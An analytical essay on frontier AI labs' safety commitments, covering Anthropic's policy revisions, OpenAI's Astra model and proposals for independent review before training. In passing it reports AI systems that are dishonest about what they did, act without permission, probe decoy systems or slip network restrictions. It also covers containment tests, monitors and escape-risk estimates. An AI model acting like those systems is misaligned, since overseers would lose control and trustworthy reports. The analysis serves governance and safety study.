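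Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, replied that these policies were risk management done wrong. He argued that companies in established industries first set the highest probability they will tolerate for a given harm, then show that their safeguards keep the risk below it. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Anthropic had given no such number. Campos thought this left companies free to promise a lot and deliver little. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" was misleading, because it presupposed that scaling could be responsible.

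Holden Karnofsky took a position between theirs. He had worked with ARC Evals on the proposal and is married to Anthropic's president, which he disclosed. He wrote that the world was not ready for what was coming, and that he would pause everything if it were up to him. But it was not up to him, and he doubted that a partial pause would help, so he regarded the policies as a good compromise between people with very different views. He did not want anyone to treat them as a substitute for regulation.

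### Seoul, and OpenAI's rival clause

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and the document included no penalties.

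GovAI counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least four of the sixteen still lacked one. The promise not to develop a model has fared worse. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading laboratories had weakened or dropped their pledges to stop unilaterally.

OpenAI had already qualified its position a year earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

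These conditions have some value, particularly the duty to announce. The last one is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, almost anything OpenAI does is more protective. The remaining limit is that the change must not add meaningfully to overall risk, but OpenAI judges this itself, after the rival's release has already raised the baseline risk.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

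In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge nine months later, in version 3.0. Together, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the GovAI analysis trace the changes that affected when the company would stop.

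| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledged to pause without adequate safeguards; allowed loosening only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Removed the sixfold buffer; allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
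| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security must prevent |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause; turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Added that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. One was that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a study ends, a more powerful model already exists. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments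 and other companies to act together, but such ambiguous evidence persuaded hardly anyone. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth.

Some of the higher safeguards were also more than any single company could achieve. The think tank RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it considers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

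Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It gave up the pledge because it expected this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

Williams and Freund raise another problem that I think should worry supporters of any threshold that a lab applies to itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant enormous expense or a pause, so the people deciding had a strong reason to say it hadn't. A stricter penalty makes this worse by giving them even more reason to answer dishonestly.

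They were still uneasy about the change. They thought that without the pledge, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Governments could hardly ignore a company that actually paused, but they could ignore a report conceding high risk if it was published alongside a new product. Some people had believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so its new promises may carry less weight. Other companies could copy the retreat without copying the new reports that came with it. Anthropic would also still be "grading its own homework", because the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

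They ended up mildly in favour because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. That seems right, but Anthropic also had options in between, such as promising to stop for three months after crossing a high threshold. This would have been much less burdensome than an open-ended pause and kept some of the signal.

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match their safety before going on. But the bar for "highly capable" is very high. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive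 cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. A model could be quite dangerous well before either condition is met, without triggering a duty to delay. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

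### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. The company released Astra two days later.

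The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model. The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), OpenAI tightened its security requirements, paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet them, and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

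Whether this complied depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the requirements that OpenAI drew up in early August were its Critical standard, it was entitled to continue any work that met them. If the standard had to be part of the framework, OpenAI was not entitled to continue, because Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI can defend the first reading, since the wording ends the halt once the company itself has *specified* a standard. It is harder to argue that OpenAI met the expectation of an earlier update. If Astra already had in August the abilities that OpenAI confirmed in September, the company reached the Critical level before it revised its rules.

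The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI restricted the release, giving the advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through a programme for defenders. In tests where people tried to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set up decoy systems that the models had no permission to enter. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into them in 56 percent of comparable tests, while Astra kept to its task.

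This is a real improvement, though 8.5 percent of the prohibited requests still got through. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of getting at least one answer in eight tries. In practice, attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can monitor and ban users, so the true danger could be lower. The safeguards might also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

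OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were enough for a Critical model. Under its December 2023 framework, it could deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or lower with safeguards switched on. The 2025 version has no such cut-off. An internal group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company may well have judged correctly, but outsiders have no set threshold to check its decision against.

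The 2025 revision loosened some commitments, but it also made the Critical level in cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023, a model reached that level only if it could find such flaws "across all software projects" or run novel attacks by itself. The revision changed "all software projects" to many hardened systems. Under the older wording, OpenAI would have had more room to argue that Astra fell short of Critical, and it might have felt no obligation to pause anything.

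### When the author can rewrite the promise

Hubinger was right that companies would accept conditional promises more readily than a pause, and that governments would build on those promises, as California and New York did. But those states required companies to publish frameworks and follow them, without specifying what should make a company stop. Most of the pauses he expected have not happened. The closest was the partial halt on Astra, which lasted weeks.

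Campos was largely right that the thresholds were vague. Anthropic itself concluded that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and it never fully defined its higher safety levels. His expectation that the policies would do more harm than good is harder to support. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biology and chemistry questions, and it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. The filters exist, though the company is the source for the claim that the policy led to them. Karnofsky's compromise proved popular but fragile, and he led the work on the version of Anthropic's policy that removed the pledge to pause.

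Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that rulers are not bound by their own laws, because whoever can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Ordinary promises are different because someone else has the power to release the promiser. For example, a company that borrows money often agrees to limits on further borrowing, and it needs the lender's consent to change them. Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their safety policies without the consent of anyone outside the company. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its mission, which provides some check, though an internal one.

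By Hobbes's standard, then, these documents are announcements of intent, though they still have some use. A company that has told its staff, customers and regulators what it will do faces some consequences for going back on it, and under California's law it can also be fined for breaking its framework while that version is in force. The promise holds as long as keeping it is less of a burden than breaking or rewriting it. Anthropic's record fits this fairly closely. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, at what it calls reasonable cost, after narrowing the security standard that same month. It dropped the pledge to pause when it could see that keeping it might mean stopping for a long time.

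A laboratory's power to rewrite its commitments matters most when a model is near a threshold, which is also when the laboratory learns things that might justify a change. One option would be to apply weaker rules only to models whose training has not yet begun, and stricter rules immediately. The laboratory could then correct a bad test for its next model, but could not excuse the model that had just failed. This would work only if someone outside the laboratory could enforce it.

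## Independent review before a large training run

A laboratory loses least if it stops before spending anything on a training run, so this is a natural time for an outsider to check that it is following its rules. But the reviewer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and can examine only the plan, some smaller models, and the machines the laboratory intends to use for the training.

She can still learn a good deal by examining the laboratory.

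| | What she can check before the run | What only the run or later tests will show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted capability | The forecast error, and what smaller models trained the same way can do | Which abilities appear, and when |
| Training environments (practice tasks with a scorer) | Whether a model can earn a high score by cheating | Loopholes that earlier models missed |
| Containment | Whether today's strongest model can break out of the sandbox, the closed system it runs in | Whether a more capable model can |
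| Security of the weights | Whether hired attackers can steal an existing model from the same machines | Fairly little, unless the new model helps the thief |
| Monitoring | What share of planted misbehaviour the monitor flags | Whether the new model hides what it does |
| Stopping rules | Who may halt the run, on what evidence and how fast | Whether that person does it when it matters |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the time it announced its delay.

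In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* relays the company's explanation that the model was not always honest about what it had done and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. A reviewer who had only the training plan probably could not have predicted these problems.

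A laboratory would therefore need two reviews, one of its precautions before it is allowed to train a model and another of test results before it is allowed to use the model. American nuclear regulators have traditionally worked this way, issuing a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it.

### Why review before release came to seem too late

In 2023, OpenAI suggested review before training, but the main public duties in the laws that California and New York later passed apply when a developer releases a model. That timing made sense as long as a model could do little before customers had it.

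During reinforcement learning, a model may write and run code, use tools and send messages over a network. Many copies may do this at once while training is still changing their behavior. After training, the laboratory's staff use the model, often to help build the next one.

Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* says that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, unintentionally launched an attack while testing one. Reviewers who wait for a finished model may be too late, and their own tests also need containment.

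### OpenAI's safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to a model's development, including its training.

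The writer of a safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For example, the claim that a training run will not harm anyone outside the company might rest on three smaller claims: the model is unlikely to try anything harmful, it could not get out if it tried, and someone would catch it in time if it did get out. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for evidence under roughly these headings, which it calls alignment training, containment and monitoring.

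The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's technical precautions. Staff search the training environments for tasks that reward cheating, and fix them. They track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks the run. Automated scorers do not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, because a model penalised for an incriminating thought may stop writing such thoughts down. That would reduce monitorability, which is how well people or other systems can tell what a model is doing and why. To test containment, engineers have intermediate versions of the model from the run look for ways out. The company also stores the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

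*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the decision procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the lab follows a prepared plan to pause every run that relied on that case.

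This is a real power to refuse, and it applies before the run continues. But the people who hold it work for OpenAI, so the review is not independent in the usual sense. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to employee use and another to reach the public. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. The company's internal safety group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear how often it will.

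Mowshowitz would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that one layer of management does not make the decision alone. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked escape is as much evidence of what the model was trying to do as a successful one.

### Amodei's power to block a run

In June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a law that would apply earlier in a model's development.

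According to Mynavi News, the plan would require a laboratory to assess the risks before it begins training a new frontier model and again before its own staff use the model. The laboratory would have to report serious incidents publicly. A government agency or a government-licensed third party would test and audit the models. The law would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help improve its successors.

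The authorities could stop training, internal use or release if a model posed a risk that society should not accept. They could also stop training or deployment if a model reached a stated capability level without the safety and security required at that level. An official could apply the capability rule fairly mechanically because it specifies the safeguards in advance. People could disagree much more about which risks society should accept.

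A law like this would have to assign the burden of proof, and I suspect that choice would decide most cases, because evidence about a model that does not exist yet will usually be weak. Weak evidence would stop a run if the laboratory had to show that it was safe, but allow it if the authority had to show that it was dangerous. The standard in the 2023 letter was safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". Amodei's wording, at least in Mynavi News' account, sounds closer to requiring the authority to find a danger.

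Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, so a company that passed its review could still be sued if it had been careless. That gives a laboratory a reason to tell the reviewer about problems she might have missed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on another proposed framework. It treats liability for severe harm as the part that would give a developer's other duties consequences, and as the hardest part to define.

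### Evaluators inside the building

An outside reviewer sees only what the laboratory shows her, and embedded evaluators are meant to solve that problem. In Amodei's September essay, their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how the company trains them. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

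The precedent for independent review is banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, and the bank does not choose them.

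Anthropic's programme had started by mid-October. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that first proposed if-then commitments, received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction went too far. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

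Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz goes through the terms of these agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
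| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are useful, and Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main reason for having embedded evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases the company approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they may speak to.

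Independent review also depends on how freely employees can speak to evaluators. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the researchers broke rules on sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

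Neither programme lets an evaluator stop a run. Anthropic's evaluators can warn of a problem before training begins because they are present continuously. METR's first assignment at OpenAI concerns a run that has taken place or is under way.

Evaluators also need standards to measure a laboratory against. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Such a body could, for example, specify how testers measure a monitor and what counts as a pass. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller laboratory Cohere, asks why a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define safety standards for the whole world. His complaint would be much weaker if the companies' rivals and outside experts had votes and a separate authority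 decided who had met the standard. Without such an authority, a standards body can advise against a run but cannot refuse it.

### What the law requires now

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. By the usual estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters reaches that line after about 8.3 trillion tokens:

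6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

A laboratory plans its computing budget before a run, so the notice may well arrive before training starts, but the company does not have to wait for an answer. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can evaluate it and can have it restricted or recalled. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its European and Californian duties, covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around human oversight.

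| Rule | What it provides | Does review come before training? | Can the reviewer say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice at 10²⁵ FLOP; risk assessment and testing of the most capable models | The notice can; the assessment need not | Not to training; the Commission can act against a model on the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Only by chance, since audits follow the calendar | No |
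| California's auditor registry | A register of auditors | No; a register does not review anything | No |
| White House Accord | A voluntary promise of internal controls and outside assessment | It does not make training wait for a review | No |

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord. The Accord has therefore had some effect, even though nobody can enforce it in court.

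### One imagined review

Suppose a country has passed a law like the one Amodei has proposed, and a laboratory applies to start a large reinforcement-learning run. The numbers that follow are invented.

The application gives the dates, the compute, the data, the expected capability and a plan for monitoring, which is the kind of information that *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests companies could share. The run will last 40 days, and the model will attempt 20 million practice tasks. The laboratory expects the trained model to be a strong hacker. It attaches a safety case and the written dissent.

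The agency sends a licensed assessor, who runs two tests, and both results favour the laboratory. The attackers she hires fail to steal the weights of an existing model. When she stages a false alarm at night, the engineer on call halts a small training run in twelve minutes.

Then she looks at containment. In smaller runs, the model tried to leave its sandbox about once in 10,000 tasks. When she plants forbidden actions in the records, the monitor flags 94 percent of them. Her team's best model gets out in one attempt out of a hundred. The number of unnoticed escapes to expect is therefore

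20,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.06 × 1/100 = 1.2

The legal limit is 0.01 expected escapes, so the agency refuses to approve the run. The laboratory investigates and finds that most of the attempts came from tasks in which the model could reach the computer that scored it. It rebuilds those tasks, attempts fall to one in 100,000, and an improved monitor catches 98 percent of planted actions. The estimate falls to 0.04, still four times the limit. The agency approves the first tenth of the run, with 0.004 expected escapes, and will compare the model's behaviour with the forecast before considering the rest. Meanwhile, the laboratory has to reduce the risk further, because the remaining nine-tenths would still exceed the limit.

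Even these estimates understate the risk. Multiplying the figures assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but a model capable of escaping is probably also better at hiding. The formula also leaves out escapes that someone notices, even though a fast agent can do a lot in the hour it may take staff to respond. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and that staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity.

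Some evidence would justify refusing a training run even without a numerical risk estimate. If models tried to escape more often in each larger trial run and nobody could explain why, the forecast for the full run could not be relied on. Refusal would also be justified if the laboratory wouldn't show the assessor its records, or if the model's written reasoning no longer matched its actions.

### The case against reviewing in advance

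Sceptics doubt that small runs reveal enough about large ones. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A trial at a tenth of the planned scale could therefore show no sign of an ability that is complete by the time the full run is half done. Approving the run in stages helps if the stages are close together. Some precautions also work without a precise forecast, since strong security protects the weights whatever the model can do. The objection still holds for dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

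The worry about independence is harder to answer, because there is already evidence for it. Mother Jones reports that after the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. One investigator said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Anthropic has given METR far more time. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their effort keeping up with the paperwork.

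A law could fix part of this by letting an agency choose the reviewers, pay them from a fee on every laboratory, and demand records. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But access and independence are of limited use if the examiner hesitates to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

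Using compute to decide which runs need review also creates a technical problem. Suppose a laboratory uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning that makes the model a far better hacker. A rule that counted only the new run's compute would not cover it, because the run falls below the American threshold of 10²⁶. California and New York avoid this by adding later training to the total, but then every minor adjustment to a model already above the threshold counts too. A better rule would use total compute to decide which models the law covers and require a new review for any substantial reinforcement-learning run on them. Better tools can still make a model more capable without any training, which is a good argument for Amodei's additional assessment before internal use.

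Officials could punish a company by refusing its training runs, just as they could by blocking its releases, or approve a friend's run on weak evidence. They could also become too cautious, since people blame regulators for disasters they allow but rarely for cures they delay. Clear grounds for decisions, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal would help. Without a review law, officials may still try to stop development. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards. A judge deciding that request would have no agreed technical standard to apply, and a review law could supply one.

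The last objection is that delay helps rivals. OpenAI says that tighter security has caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it monitors. A review that bound every laboratory in a country would at least spread the burden among domestic competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that their appeals to government are requests for protection from competition. But one laboratory's restraint does not restrain the others. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

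Foreign rivals would not face the same review. Amodei would address this by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful. If that lead is several months, they could undergo a review of a few weeks and stay ahead, particularly when the assessor can work while the laboratory is still preparing the run.

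## What the laboratories have said about limiting growth

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. A month later, the open letter quoted the essay's sentence about review before training and limits on growth, but that sentence is more tentative than the letter's use of it suggests.

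### The passage of February 2023

OpenAI began by calling it "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". This is the firmest statement in the passage, because it applies to OpenAI itself and has no conditions. But the only thing OpenAI said it would do was discuss audits in more detail later that year.

OpenAI then used weaker wording, saying only that "at some point" review before training "may be important". It did not say what would mark that point, such as a capability, a date or an accident, or who would announce it.

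OpenAI qualified the limit on growth with the same "at some point" and "may", and it could not meet the condition by itself because the limit was for "the most advanced efforts to agree" on. The limit would apply to "the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", which leaves out the computing power that serves customers. It also would not cap the size of a training run. If laboratories that had been quadrupling their training compute every year agreed to double it instead, their runs after three years would be 8 times as large rather than 64 times. OpenAI gave no rate and did not say whether the limit would apply to a company's largest run or to everything it trained in a year.

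OpenAI ended the passage by calling for public standards on when to stop a training run, and for governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale. Elsewhere in the essay it went a little further, writing that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures will likely be important".

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI risk, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. There may be no single moment when a threat becomes real, and a company that profits from waiting is a poor judge of whether it has. He also thought the harm began well before AI became dangerous, because even harmless chatbots brought dangerous AI closer. Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043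 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but on those figures people working on alignment would have about eight years instead of twenty.

He also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind "at some point". On this reasoning, a careful company with a two-year lead can use that lead only once. Safety researchers would learn more from two extra years with nearly dangerous models than with weak ones, so the company should keep going now and slow down later. A related argument is that if researchers find the easy algorithmic gains early, later progress will depend on buying enormous computers, which is slow and hard to hide.

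Alexander doubted both arguments because nobody's lead had lasted and the alignment researchers he knew already had enough work with existing models. He also objected that the plan needed companies to start behaving responsibly just as their products became most valuable. He has been right about the leads so far. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said, almost four years later, that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

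Still, Alexander did not dismiss the essay. He wrote that OpenAI had added "things that look like commitments" and that people should try to turn them into real ones. He wanted "trigger-action plans", much like the if-then commitments that followed later that year. OpenAI's charter already committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, for example one with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But Alexander asked who would estimate that chance and who would decide which rivals were safety-conscious.

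Readers disagreed about whether the passage was a promise because it sounds like policy but doesn't say when growth would be limited, to what rate, or who would judge. The signatories of the open letter read it as a condition that had now been met. Brian Chau, whom Alexander quotes, read it as advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. On a plain reading, OpenAI admitted that a promise might one day be necessary but did not make one.

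### From compute to automated research

Three months later, OpenAI leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI *capability* at the frontier to a certain rate per year. A new body, somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would back the agreement. It could inspect systems above a threshold, require audits and restrict deployment.

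Capability is closer than compute to what people are worried about, but it has no unit of measurement. Nobody could say what a 20 percent annual increase in capability would mean, and the three did not suggest a figure. They settled for tracking compute and energy instead. They also ruled out a complete halt, because the benefits were too large to give up and stopping everyone would require something like global surveillance.

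By July 2026 the worry had moved to AI that speeds up AI research. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatures at launch, including some from chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for tools to pace "automated AI development" in particular, but did not say how fast would be too fast.

One of the signatories was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His main reason was that OpenAI was losing its best method of monitoring. The company reads a model's written chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and three things are making this less reliable:

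- models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, and supervision teaches them what to hide;
- they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it;
- they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki expected voluntary slowdowns to become common and wrote in his essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than anything in the 2023 passage because it doesn't depend on rivals acting first, though OpenAI still decides what is needed. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to remain at the frontier. He thought the much faster research that might follow was not necessarily right for the field as a whole.

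Anyone limiting the pace of automated research would first have to measure it. OpenAI published figures on the same day as the essay. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. A limit based on hours of work would therefore have treated OpenAI as far more automated than a limit based on planning would have.

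METR measured results instead. Using Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff, it estimated this autumn that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. That rate is more useful to limit, but estimating it required privileged access.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could monitor their models better. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart AI becomes *relative to people*, which could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold,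 and at the first threshold the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman thought such limits necessary even for perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

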